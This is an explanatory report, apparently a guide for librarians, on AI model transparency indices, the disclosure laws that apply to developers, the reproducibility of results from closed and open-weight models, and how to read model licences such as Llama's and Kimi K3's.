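These figures come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at several American universities have run since 2023. The latest edition, from December 2025, scores each company's main model on 100 indicators worth one point each. Thirty-four cover the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 cover its use after release.

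Seven companies wrote reports on their own models. The Index team wrote the other six from public documents, which an AI agent helped find. Two team members then independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. Companies could then correct the record or disclose more, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average. A company's score therefore partly reflects how much effort it put into taking part.

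The mean score was 41, down 17 points from 2024, but much of that drop came from changes to the indicators rather than from companies becoming more secretive. The team had replaced 55 indicators, left only nine unchanged and made some stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities in terms as vague as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

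The set of companies changed too. Nine companies appear in both editions, and their average fell by only 5 or 6 points, from roughly 55 to 49. The four newcomers averaged about 22. Among the nine, IBM rose by 31 points and Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, rose by 16. Mistral lost 37, but the team had switched from scoring one of its open-weight models to scoring a closed one. The clearest evidence of a real decline comes from companies such as AI21 and OpenAI, which have stopped answering some questions they used to answer.

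Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before.

### Whether open-weight developers disclose more

| Main model | Scores | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight (5 companies) | IBM 95, AI21 Labs 66, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 | 50 | 32 |
| Closed (8 companies) | Writer 72, Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, Mistral 18, Midjourney 14, xAI 14 | 35 | 37 |

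The open-weight developers have a higher mean score than the closed developers but a lower median. IBM and AI21 account for the whole lead in the mean, since the other three open-weight developers average 30. One point of the difference is also automatic, because publishing the weights is itself an indicator.

A gap of this size could easily arise by chance. There are 1,287 ways to pick five companies out of 13, and in 199 of them (about 15%) the five average at least 50. The companies are also not a random sample of developers.

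A company's customers seem to matter more to its score than whether its model's weights are public. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 and Amazon) averaged 68, and the other nine averaged 29. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks and so asks more questions. But 13 companies are too few to properly separate this explanation from others. For example, companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those that didn't, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

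The scores show that a developer can publish its weights and disclose little else, as DeepSeek and Alibaba did, or keep its weights private and disclose a lot, as Writer did. They don't show how developers of fully open models compare, because the Index covers only companies, which leaves out the universities behind Apertus and the non-profit institute behind Olmo.

### Anthropic and DeepSeek compared

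Anthropic, a closed developer, and DeepSeek, an open-weight one, can be compared on fairly even terms because neither wrote its own report for the Index and both responded to the team's first draft. The table gives the number of indicators each company satisfied, calculated from the percentages that Wan and colleagues publish.

| Subject | Indicators | Anthropic (Claude 4) | DeepSeek (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|
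| How the company obtained its data | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| Size, contents and availability of the data | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Computing power | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Risks and risk tests | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Safeguards in the model | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Monitoring after release | 7 | 4 | 0 |

The two developers disclose almost the same amount about their data. DeepSeek scores one point more because it stated how much data it used, which would not help a librarian who wants to know what languages the data was in. DeepSeek disclosed more about computing power, including the hardware and how long the final training run took.

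Anthropic disclosed far more about safety than DeepSeek. It published the results of risk tests when it released the model, named outside organisations that had tested it, and reported how well its safeguards worked. DeepSeek listed its safeguards but published no comparable tests of them. Readers still have to take Anthropic's results partly on trust, since IBM was the only company to release a risk test that outsiders could reproduce.

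Anyone with enough hardware, time and skill can download R1 and run the missing safety tests, but they can't reconstruct the missing data this way. For an institution with no staff to do the testing, Claude 4 came with more useful safety information, although the public can't download the model.

Both models are old, so the comparison is more useful as a guide to what to look for in the companies' current documents than as an assessment of their current models.

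### Measurements across many models

The Index examines one model per company. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers the 200 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in each of 265 weeks between June 2020 and August 2025. These 2,875 models account for about half of all downloads. Trained annotators checked whether the developers had disclosed the training data and whether that data was available.

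In 2022, 79.3% of downloads were of models whose data was both disclosed and available. The share fell to 58.5% in 2023, 53.5% in 2024 and about 39% in 2025, the first year in which more downloads went to models with undisclosed data.

These are shares of downloads, so the drop doesn't mean that half the developers changed their policies. In the earlier period, about three quarters of downloads were of small models that classify text or turn it into numbers for a search engine. People have since moved to image generators and much larger language models, whose developers tend to disclose less. The figures also cover image and sound models, not just chatbots. Whatever the cause, someone choosing among popular models will now find less disclosure. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the description of the data that the Open Source AI Definition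 requires, though less famous models such as Olmo 3 do better.

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) is a German benchmark that gives every model a transparency score. A team at Bundesdruckerei, the federal government's printing company, wrote it for public offices choosing a language model. The team turned the EU's documentation form into 20 questions and added one about whether the model's developer had signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Two people searched the developer's website, model cards and papers, and gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points. An AI agent also scored the answers, and a team member reviewed the 27.4% of cases where it disagreed with the humans.

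The 39 models averaged 26.9 out of 42. Apertus 70B came first with 38, and gpt-oss-120b tied for third with 31, although OpenAI has not published its training data. A model can score fairly well without published data because many of the questions are easy, such as those about its version and release date. On average, the models earned 97% of the points for architecture, 48% for training and data, and 11.5% for computing and energy. Only seven models came with full documentation of how the developer selected and cleaned the data.

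The lowest score, 18, went to Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral 8x7B, which another company made by fine-tuning a Mistral model. Companies that adapt a model usually document their own changes and don't repeat what the original developer disclosed. As with the licence, it helps to check the base model's documentation too.

Developers that had signed the Code of Practice averaged 27.6 for transparency, compared with 26.3 for the others, but 2 of the signatories' points came from signing itself. Without that question, their average would be 25.6, slightly below the others'.

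In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) focused on safety information for the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. They searched the model cards for words connected with risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and bias. All but two of the models had a card, and 75.2% of them had fields for safety information. The amount of information in a card varied considerably by developer but had almost no relation to the model's popularity.

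The 75.2% figure is generous because a word search counts vague warnings as well as careful tests. Chae and colleagues read the cards and found that in many of them the developer warned that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing any test, any observed failure, or the kind of pressure under which the safeguards stopped working. Developers also rarely explained which other models had influenced theirs. If a developer trained its model on another model's answers, or used another model to judge which answers were better, its model could have picked up the other's pattern of refusing questions, and a user would have no way to know.

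### Why developers withhold information

Anthropic gave the Index team the same one-sentence reason for withholding information on 27 of the 100 indicators, calling the information "proprietary and not disclosed publicly to protect competitive advantages". Google was more specific, arguing that the amount of computing, the number of parameters, the architecture and a summary of the data could together reveal its methods to competitors.

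IBM is a counterexample, since it earned every point for development resources and still sells its models. It published an estimated cost of $10 million for its Granite 3 8B model. Writer, which keeps its weights private, gave a cost of $7 million to $8 million. But these models were cheap compared with the leading ones, and a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has more to lose by explaining how it built it.

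Copyright is another likely reason, although companies are less inclined to give it. Wan and colleagues point to the lawsuits over training data, one of which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. A list of sources could become evidence in a future case. Writers would answer that they need the list to find out whether a company used their work. The fear of lawsuits also doesn't explain why only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, since companies already have permission to use that data. A contract may forbid a company to name these sources, but the Index usually gives the point to a company that says so.

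Google also argued that disclosure could enable misuse. Attackers who knew where a company collected its data could plant harmful material there, and details of a model's design might help them find weaknesses. This is a good argument against publishing everything, but it is less convincing against the Index's questions about data sources, which ask only for the five largest sources of each kind. Google and Anthropic both described publicly how they protect their weights from theft, so they evidently accept that some security information is safe to share. A developer can also show sensitive material to auditors without publishing it, as IBM does with its training data.

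The case for secrecy seems strongest for the exact prompts used in some safety tests, because attackers can reuse a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. A developer that withholds them can still publish the number of attempts, the failure rate and the name of whoever ran the test. Wan and colleagues suspect that developers sometimes withhold information for fear of lawsuits, since publishing evidence of a risk may make it easier for injured customers to sue.

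### What the law requires developers to publish

The main European rule on public disclosure is the EU AI Act's requirement that companies offering a general-purpose model in the EU publish a summary of its training data, following an official template. As Wan and colleagues explain, this applies to all such developers, including those that have not signed the Code of Practice. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and penalties apply from 2 August 2026.

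The Act requires more documentation than this, but most of it goes to regulators and to companies that build on the model, and some open source models are exempt from part of it. The public summary is therefore the first thing a librarian should look for. It should name more sources than many model cards do, though it won't contain the data itself. The Index team based its questions about data on the same categories and expects scores to rise in the next edition.

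American state laws are mostly about safety. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A similar law in Illinois takes effect at the same time. The incident reports go to the authorities, so a buyer can't count on seeing them.

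None of this helps much with smaller models. Chae and colleagues note that the rules on disclosing safety risks apply mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations in the EU or 10²⁶ in California. AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that it had trained its model with 6 × 10²³ operations, about a seventeenth of the EU's threshold and less than a hundredth of California's. Most models on Hugging Face are probably smaller still, since half of the downloads in 2025 were of models with no more than about 406 million parameters.

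An outsider often can't tell whether a model is above the threshold, either. Of the 13 companies in the Index, only IBM and Writer published how much computation their final training run used. For any other model, the profile can record that a safety framework exists, but "not disclosed" may mean that the developer broke the law or that the law never applied.

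## Making results repeatable

Few developers publish enough for outsiders to repeat their tests, and the results of researchers who use language models are often hard to repeat too. Suppose the library gives its chatbot 100 old questions from visitors, and a librarian marks 86 of the answers correct. A colleague in the next town could check that result in three ways.

| Aim | What the colleague does | What she needs |
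|---|---|---|
| Rerun the study | Sends the same 100 questions to the same model | The same version, instructions and settings. She can use her own copy of the weights, or a provider has to keep that version running. |
| Repeat it with new data | Uses 100 questions from her own visitors | A full description of the method, and the same model if the claim is about that model. |
| Retrain the model to test a cause | Trains a copy without the library guides that may have taught it the answers | The training data, code and settings, and enough chips to use them. |

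A rerun can expose a mistake in the original work, but if all 100 questions were unusually easy, it will produce the same inflated score. Testing the model on new questions shows whether the result applies more widely, but only retraining tests whether the library guides caused the result.

Retraining a model to find the cause of a result can take less compute than expected if the suspected cause comes late in training. The chip company AMD first trained *Instella*, its fully open model with 3 billion parameters, on 4.07 trillion tokens using 128 GPUs. A second stage used 58 billion tokens, including 28.5 million from mathematics problems that the team had generated. A researcher with the first-stage weights could test whether those problems improved the model's arithmetic by running only the second stage, with and without the problems. Each run would use about 1.4% as many tokens as the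 first stage. AMD's team ran the second stage three times with different random seeds, and a researcher should do the same to see how much the scores vary by chance.

### The case against closed models in research

Michaelov and colleagues argue that closed models are unsuitable for most research about how language models behave, because of three problems.

One obstacle to repeating results is called the versioning problem. A study of a model is useful later only if the model's name still refers to the same system, and a closed model can change or disappear. GPT-4o, for example, had three dated versions, and the version a user got by default could change with each release. Some chat products also adapt to a user's past conversations, so two people may get different answers on the same day.

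The credit assignment problem is that a researcher sees the behaviour of a whole product and can't tell which part produced it. If a closed chatbot does better at arithmetic than an open-weight model, the reason might be better training or a hidden calculator.

Closed models return little besides text. This information restriction rules out the tests described earlier that need activations or the probability of a word the model didn't choose.

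The table summarises which research goals each kind of model can serve, according to Michaelov and colleagues.

| Goal | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Produce solutions that someone can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only if the provider solves the versioning problem | Yes |
| Compare models | Only if it also solves credit assignment | Yes |
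| Explain behaviour from the outputs | Only if it solves all three | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from the model's internal workings | No | Sometimes; the training data or code may also be necessary |

To solve the versioning problem, a provider would have to let users choose an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable time, and give researchers reason to trust that it will do both. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that does all three.

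### Whether GPT-4 got worse at prime numbers

The best-known example of a changing model is from 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4 answered 97.6% correctly in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

All 500 numbers were prime, however, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got full marks. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. In AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, they report that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. They also report that the models sometimes listed the divisors to check but didn't check them.

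If the March version had also called 97.6% of the composite numbers prime, it would have got 488 of the 500 primes and 12 of the 500 composites right, for a score of 500 out of 1,000. If the June version had instead called 97.6% of each group composite, it would also have scored 500, the score expected from tossing a coin.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded that the models' behaviour had changed but found no evidence that their ability had declined. This seems right, and it means the original test measured the wrong thing. The versioning problem remains, because software that relied on GPT-4's answers in March would have got nearly opposite answers in June.

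The critics could run their check because OpenAI was still running the old versions. According to a customer's list in *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI shut down both versions of GPT-3.5 in September 2024. It shut down the March version of GPT-4 in March 2026 and scheduled the June version to follow on 23 October, so probably nobody can now repeat the test on any of the four.

### How long closed models stay available

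OpenAI's programming model Codex was an early example of how withdrawing a closed model can make research hard to repeat. *The benefits of open-source AI* (Blankvoort, 2026) reports that nearly a hundred papers had used Codex by March 2023, when OpenAI announced that it would discontinue the model.

In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026), Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues searched the abstracts of biomedical papers published since 2022 and found 8,931 mentions of specific models in 5,242 papers. Closed commercial models accounted for 77.7% of the mentions and open-weight models for 12.2%. In about 42% of cases, the developer had retired the model before the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. Of 172 papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5, 57 appeared after Anthropic had retired it.

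The 42% figure is already out of date. Wolfrath and colleagues counted GPT-4o, with 1,318 mentions, as having no retirement date, but OpenAI has since announced that the model will leave the API on 14 January 2027. If all those mentions fell within the two years, the share would be 56%. Some of the papers are older, so the true figure is between 42% and 56%. The team also used GPT-4o to extract the model names from the abstracts. After 14 January, other researchers will be able to repeat that work only with a different model.

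Researchers may get little warning before a provider retires a model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, except where safety or legal compliance requires it to act faster. But on 14 October it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o three months later. A provider can also remove a model from its chat product before its API. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, so a study of ChatGPT users had to stop or switch models eleven months before a study that used the API.

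Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, which makes a later rerun possible but leaves the decision with Anthropic. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 and still offers it to paying chat users and to API users who apply. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* contains no commitment to do the same for other models. OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown, but a doctoral student probably couldn't afford it.

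Hosting companies withdraw open-weight models too. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that, a month after its measurements, the host had withdrawn four of the eight model variants in the paper's main comparison. One was Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model, so a reviewer could still run a copy of its weights.

### When a closed model is the right choice

Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for two kinds of result that don't depend on the model staying the same. If a chatbot gives one user dangerous medical advice, a saved record proves that it happened, even if the developer changes the model the next day. A mathematical proof that others have checked remains valid after the model that found it is no longer available.

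They also accept that researchers who study AI's effects on people should generally study the systems people use. An experiment on whether ChatGPT changes voters' opinions would lose much of its point if it used a model that hardly any voters have heard of. The researchers should explain why they chose that system, and their conclusions apply to the product as it was when they studied it.

Researchers shouldn't choose a closed model because of its reported scores alone. A common objection is that only closed models are good enough for some work, but Michaelov and colleagues argue that this claim is a comparison between models, and so has all three problems.

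That reply is weaker when researchers have tested the models on their own task. In *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025) use models to estimate how familiar people find English words, and compare the estimates with human ratings. In their experience, closed models do significantly better at such tasks. Once a team has checked its list of estimates against human ratings, other researchers can use the list even if the model is no longer available. The estimates closely resemble the checkable solutions that Michaelov and colleagues allow. Conde and colleagues still recommend an open model wherever its estimates are close enough to the human ratings.

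Others object that running open-weight models takes money and skill. Michaelov and colleagues answer that a convenient study teaches little if it is unreliable, and that hosting companies now offer open-weight models cheaply. They write that these services "all resolve the versioning problem", but this is too optimistic because a host can alter the model it runs.

### Why the same weights can give different answers

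The simplest cause is sampling. Software usually picks the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, so in the earlier medical example, where "flu" and "pneumonia" were almost tied, the diagnosis would vary from run to run. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, and many researchers assume the output is then fully repeatable.

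Results often aren't repeatable, because computers round numbers and the result can depend on the order of addition. For example, if a computer that keeps only three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds up to 101.

A busy server processes several people's requests together in a batch. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the chips change the order of their additions with the batch size, so other customers' requests can affect the last digits of a calculation. This can change the output when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where a tiny difference changes the next word from "eggs" to "butter", and the rest of the text then follows from that word.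 According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), researchers have observed such differences in both commercial services and offline tests.

Hardware has a similar effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, with the software always choosing the most probable token. The outputs differed at 16 bits per number, but the variation almost disappeared at 32 bits. However, 32 bits take twice the memory, so Apertus 8B would fill the library's 32 GB card and leave no working memory. Special software can also produce identical output whatever the batch. Updates to ordinary software may change the calculations, so its version number matters too.

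Quantisation changes a model's weights. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested whether a simple program could tell text written by quantised Llama 3 models from text written by the 16-bit originals. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the program scored 0.99 for the 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits and 1.00 at 4 bits. For the 8-billion-parameter model it scored 0.45 and 0.53, which is about the same as guessing. The measure is rough, since the program scored 0.37 on two versions of the larger model that should have been almost indistinguishable. It also detects differences in wording, and the quantised model's wording may be no worse than the original's.

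Someone using a hosting company may not know that any of this has happened. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes an audit from mid-2024 of nine companies that hosted four Llama models. For 11 of the 31 services tested, the distribution of outputs differed from that of the weights Meta had released.

Some hosts also seem to add instructions. *AgentProv* (2026) compared the input token counts that hosts reported with the researchers' own counts for the same messages. Five of nine services reported extra tokens, which suggests a hidden system prompt. The credit assignment problem can therefore affect open-weight models too.

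Researchers can test a host if they have a trusted copy of the weights. For *DiFR* (2025), researchers sent 2,000 prompts to five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B and compared the answers with those from their own 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions. The hosts' scores varied substantially, with three diverging more from the 16-bit version than the other two. Quantising a model to make it cheaper to run is reasonable if the host tells its customers. *Token Arena* (2026), which rates how closely hosts match the original model, penalises only undisclosed changes.

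### How often repetitions succeed

*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to repeat published studies that used commercial models. The team examined 85 papers from two software engineering conferences in 2024, of which 69 used OpenAI's models. Of those 69, 18 came with code and data that looked complete, and the team could run only five of those.

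They reran each of the five up to 30 times, or until the cost reached about $500. An original figure counted as reproduced if it was within the middle 95% of the new results.

| What the study tested | Original figures reproduced |
|---|---|
| Translating programs into other languages | None of 2 |
| Summarising code | None |
| Writing search patterns from descriptions | 5 of 26 |
| Finding security flaws | About two thirds |
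| Parsing computer logs | 25 of 32 |

No study was fully reproducible, and Angermeir and colleagues judged the last two partly reproducible. The largest gap was in the first study, which reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs correctly, while the reruns gave 46% to 55%. The paper didn't name the exact version of GPT-4, so the team had to guess which one to use.

The test is strict in that, even if nothing had changed, about one in twenty figures would fall outside a 95% range by chance, which is one or two of the 32 in the log study. Some of that study's ranges were also very narrow. In one case, the original figure was 0.857 and the lowest rerun was 0.862, a difference few users would notice.

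The most common faults were missing files and unspecified software versions, which affected six papers each, while retired models affected five. Three of the 13 papers that the team couldn't run relied on retired models, and all three had other faults. Better-organised files would probably have made more of these studies repeatable than a different choice of model. The team excluded papers that didn't use OpenAI, so there is no success rate for open-weight models to compare with.

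Model retirement has since become a bigger obstacle. The team used versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that were due to shut down on 23 October 2026, so its own reruns probably can no longer be repeated either.

Researchers can still replicate a finding with other models when the original model is no longer available. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) revisited a 2025 experiment in which a model wrote autobiographical entries about a real person. Because the original prompts were archived, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 could receive the same input for the same sample of 60 days. None of their entries passed a check against the records of the person's life, much the same as in 2025. When GPT-5.4 also received extracts from the records, 10 of its 60 entries passed.

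Repeating a test on a newer model can give misleading results if the settings don't suit that model. *IatroBench* (2026) compared how much clinical information models gave to laypeople and to physicians. The gap was +0.82 for GPT-4o, which gave laypeople less, but −0.52 for GPT-5.2 and −1.27 for GPT-5.4. The newer models appeared to give physicians less because they had returned some empty answers to them, nearly always after using up the limit of 2,048 output tokens. A team that had saved only the scores would have missed the empty answers.

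### A working procedure

Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) give eight guidelines in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* and say which parts are required for each type of study. The steps below draw on their advice, the checklist by Michaelov and colleagues, and the problems described above.

1. Write down the claim. "This model answered 86 of these questions correctly on 2 December" needs less evidence than "This model is good at library questions."
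2. Record the model's full name and version, and the dates of all requests. For downloaded weights, also record the source, the download date and a hash of each file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and a colleague whose file gives the same code almost certainly has the same weights.
3. Record the precision of the weights, the software versions, the type and number of chips, and the batch size. If a company hosts the model, name it, ask about the precision, and compare the input tokens it reports with your own count.
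4. Save all instructions and questions exactly as sent, with the temperature, the output limit and any random seed. Baltes and colleagues cite a finding that the formatting of a prompt alone can change accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.
5. Send each question as a new request, since earlier questions in a conversation can affect later answers.
6. Archive every output, including errors and empty answers, along with the marks. Others can then mark the answers again after the model has gone. Archive open weights too, if the licence allows it.
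7. Run the test several times and report the range as well as the average.
8. Test at least one open-weight model on the same questions.

Repeated runs measure how much a model's score varies on the same questions, but not how much it would vary on different ones. Suppose five runs of the library's test give 84, 87, 85, 88 and 86 correct answers. The average is 86, and the model is fairly consistent on these questions. But a different 100 questions might be harder. The usual formula puts the margin of error from the choice of questions at 1.96 × √(0.86 × 0.14 ÷ 100), or about 7 percentage points. More runs would not reduce this margin, but using 400 questions would halve it.

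Later researchers can use the open-weight model as a fixed point of comparison. If next year's closed model scores 95 on a new set of questions, the library can test its saved open-weight model on the same questions. If that model's score has also risen by nine points, the new questions are probably easier. But the comparison has to be fair. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* describes a team that rechecked seven papers claiming that a training method had improved models' reasoning. The improvements vanished because the scores the papers had reported for the original models were too low.

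Here is a bad methods paragraph for the library's test:

> We asked ChatGPT 100 questions from library visitors, and it answered 90% of them correctly. We set the temperature to zero to make the results reproducible.

If a paper says only that it tested ChatGPT at temperature zero, a reader can't tell which model ChatGPT was using, when the test took place, what the instructions were, or who marked the answers. Chat products often don't let users set the temperature, so the authors may have used the API instead. Even temperature zero wouldn't have guaranteed the same answers each time. Eight of the 85 papers that Angermeir and colleagues examined used only general descriptions of the model, such as "LLM" or "ChatGPT".

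A better version, with invented details and results, might read:

> We sent 100 questions from visitors to gpt-6.1-sol through OpenAI's API on 1–3 December 2026. We sent each question five times, each time as a new request, with an output limit of 4,000 tokens and all other settings at their defaults. We also put each question five times to Apertus 1.5 8B, which we downloaded from Hugging Face on 30 November. We ran it at 16-bit precision on one RTX 5090, one request at a time, at temperature 0.7 with seeds 1 to 5. Two librarians marked the answers without knowing which model had written them. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 90 correct answers per run (range 88–91) and Apertus 81 (range 79–84). The archive contains the questions, instructions, software versions, file hashes, all 1,000 answers and the marks. These results describe GPT-6.1 Sol on the dates above, and OpenAI may since have changed or retired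 it.

With this paragraph and the archive, the colleague in the next town can rerun Apertus and expect a similar score. She may not be able to rerun GPT-6.1 Sol, but she can read its 500 answers and decide whether she agrees with the marks.

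## Reading the licence for use and redistribution

The librarians can include the Apertus weights in their archive because the Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone redistribute them. Other downloadable models have licences that limit who may use them or how people may share copies. Six questions cover most of what matters in an unfamiliar licence.

1. Who may use the model? Some licences exclude large companies or people in certain places.
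2. What may they use it for? The licence may rule out commercial work or refer to a list of forbidden uses.
3. May they change it, for example by fine-tuning?
4. May they pass on the original weights or a changed version?
5. What has to go with each copy? This is usually a copyright notice, and sometimes a label or a particular name.
6. What may they do with the outputs? The most common restriction is on using them to train another model.

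### Permissive licences, use policies and terms of service

| | MIT | Apache 2.0 | Llama licence | Closed model's terms of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Anyone | Anyone | Companies with over 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission | Customers the provider accepts |
| For what | Any purpose | Any purpose | Anything outside a list of forbidden uses | Anything outside a list of forbidden uses |
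| Change it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only through the provider's fine-tuning service, if it has one |
| Pass it on | Yes | Yes | Yes, with Meta's terms attached | No |
| What goes with copies | The copyright and permission notice | The licence, existing notices and a statement of changes | The licence, a notice file and the words "Built with Llama" | There is no copy |
| Outputs | No conditions | No conditions | Depends on the version | Usually no training of competing models |

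Lawyers call MIT and Apache 2.0 permissive licences because they attach few conditions. Apache 2.0 also lets users use the contributors' patents, but ends that permission for anyone who sues claiming that the licensed work infringes a patent. Both licences are much older than today's chatbots, but Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, says in TechTarget's *A legal minefield* that applying permissive software licences to models is fairly straightforward.

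Some developers want to share a model widely and still forbid harmful uses. The BLOOM and Llama teams put their forbidden uses in the licence. Alibaba released most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and published a separate usage policy, which the model cards don't mention. Chae and colleagues doubt that such a policy binds anyone. Apache 2.0 gives broad rights without requiring the user to accept anything, and it already lists all the conditions for passing on copies. American courts have also been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to.

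The Apertus team has a better argument, because users must accept its policy before they download the weights, so the library would have agreed to it. But Apache 2.0 allows the library to give a copy to another library, whose staff may never have agreed to the policy.

Meta's licence terms change between versions of Llama, so each version's terms need to be checked separately. In 2024, with Llama 3.1, Meta dropped its ban on using Llama to train competing models. TechTarget describes the licence as containing that ban, and *ModelGo Zero License*, a submission to the Open Source Initiative for a different model licence, quotes a clause to that effect, but neither account applies from Llama 3.1 onwards. People may now train other models on Llama's outputs, provided that the name of any such model they distribute begins with "Llama". The use policy for Llama 3.2 withheld the licence for that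 version's multimodal models, which take in pictures as well as text, from people and companies based in the EU, although they could use products that others had built with the models. Meta kept this restriction for Llama 4, whose models are all multimodal, so a library in France would have to rule out Llama 4 before comparing anything else.

Someone who uses a model through a website or an API is subject to the provider's terms of service, even if the same model's weights are available under a licence. For example, Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026), which the company can update, cover its website and apps. A person who has downloaded Kimi K3 needs to read the licence instead.

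### Kimi K3 from the licence text

The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page starts much like the MIT licence. It gives anyone free permission to use, copy, change, fine-tune, publish and sell the model, subject to five numbered clauses.

Clause 1 requires people to keep the copyright and permission notice with copies and to obey the law. There is no list of forbidden uses.

Clause 2 covers businesses that sell access to models. Moonshot calls this "Model as a Service" and defines it as letting outsiders run or fine-tune a language model with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. If a company or any of its affiliates runs such a business, and their combined revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, the company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 commercially.

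Suppose a hosting company took in $12 million over the past year and its sister company, which sells office furniture, took in $9 million. Together they are over the limit, even if only $5,000 of that revenue came from K3. The furniture company would also need an agreement before putting a K3 chatbot in its online shop, because the clause covers any commercial purpose and counts affiliates. If the group had no hosting business, the furniture company could launch the chatbot without an agreement. The definition excludes products that contain the model only as part of a specific feature, and services that only relay requests to someone else's copy of the model.

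Clause 3 requires a commercial product to display "Kimi K3" prominently if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Clause 2 also has a $20 million threshold, but it applies to a whole group's revenue over a year. The clause 3 revenue threshold is equivalent to $240 million a year.

Clause 4 exempts internal use from both requirements, along with use through Moonshot's own products or its certified partners. Use doesn't count as internal if it makes the outputs available to third parties. The exemption therefore covers a bank that summarises its own files with K3, but not a consultant who pastes K3's text into a client's report or, strictly, a researcher who prints K3's answers in a paper. Consultants and researchers rarely need the exemption, though. The researcher isn't selling anything, and the requirements affect the consultant only if the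 firm belongs to a group that sells model access or has an extremely successful product.

Clause 5 disclaims any warranty for the model or its outputs. If the library's chatbot gave a visitor harmful advice, the library could not expect Moonshot to pay.

### What changed from Kimi K2

The licence for K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), adds one sentence to the MIT text, requiring large products to display "Kimi K2". The thresholds are the same as in K3's clause 3. A host with revenue of $21 million a year could therefore sell access to K2 without contacting Moonshot, but would need a contract before selling access to K3.

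Interconnected expects Moonshot to get a share of the revenue from these contracts. Most of the early hosts charged exactly what Moonshot did for K3, which fits that expectation but doesn't prove it, since hosts might have copied the price. Almost nothing changed for a researcher with enough hardware to run K3, but one who rents it from a host now depends on an agreement between that host and Moonshot.

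A host needs no such agreement for models under plain MIT terms. TechTarget reports that early DeepSeek releases had a custom licence with restrictions on use, and that more recent ones use MIT. Willison mentions in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*, a collection of his notes on licences that fall short of open source, that Z.ai also released its July 2025 GLM models under MIT. A company of any size can sell access to these MIT-licensed models without displaying their names.

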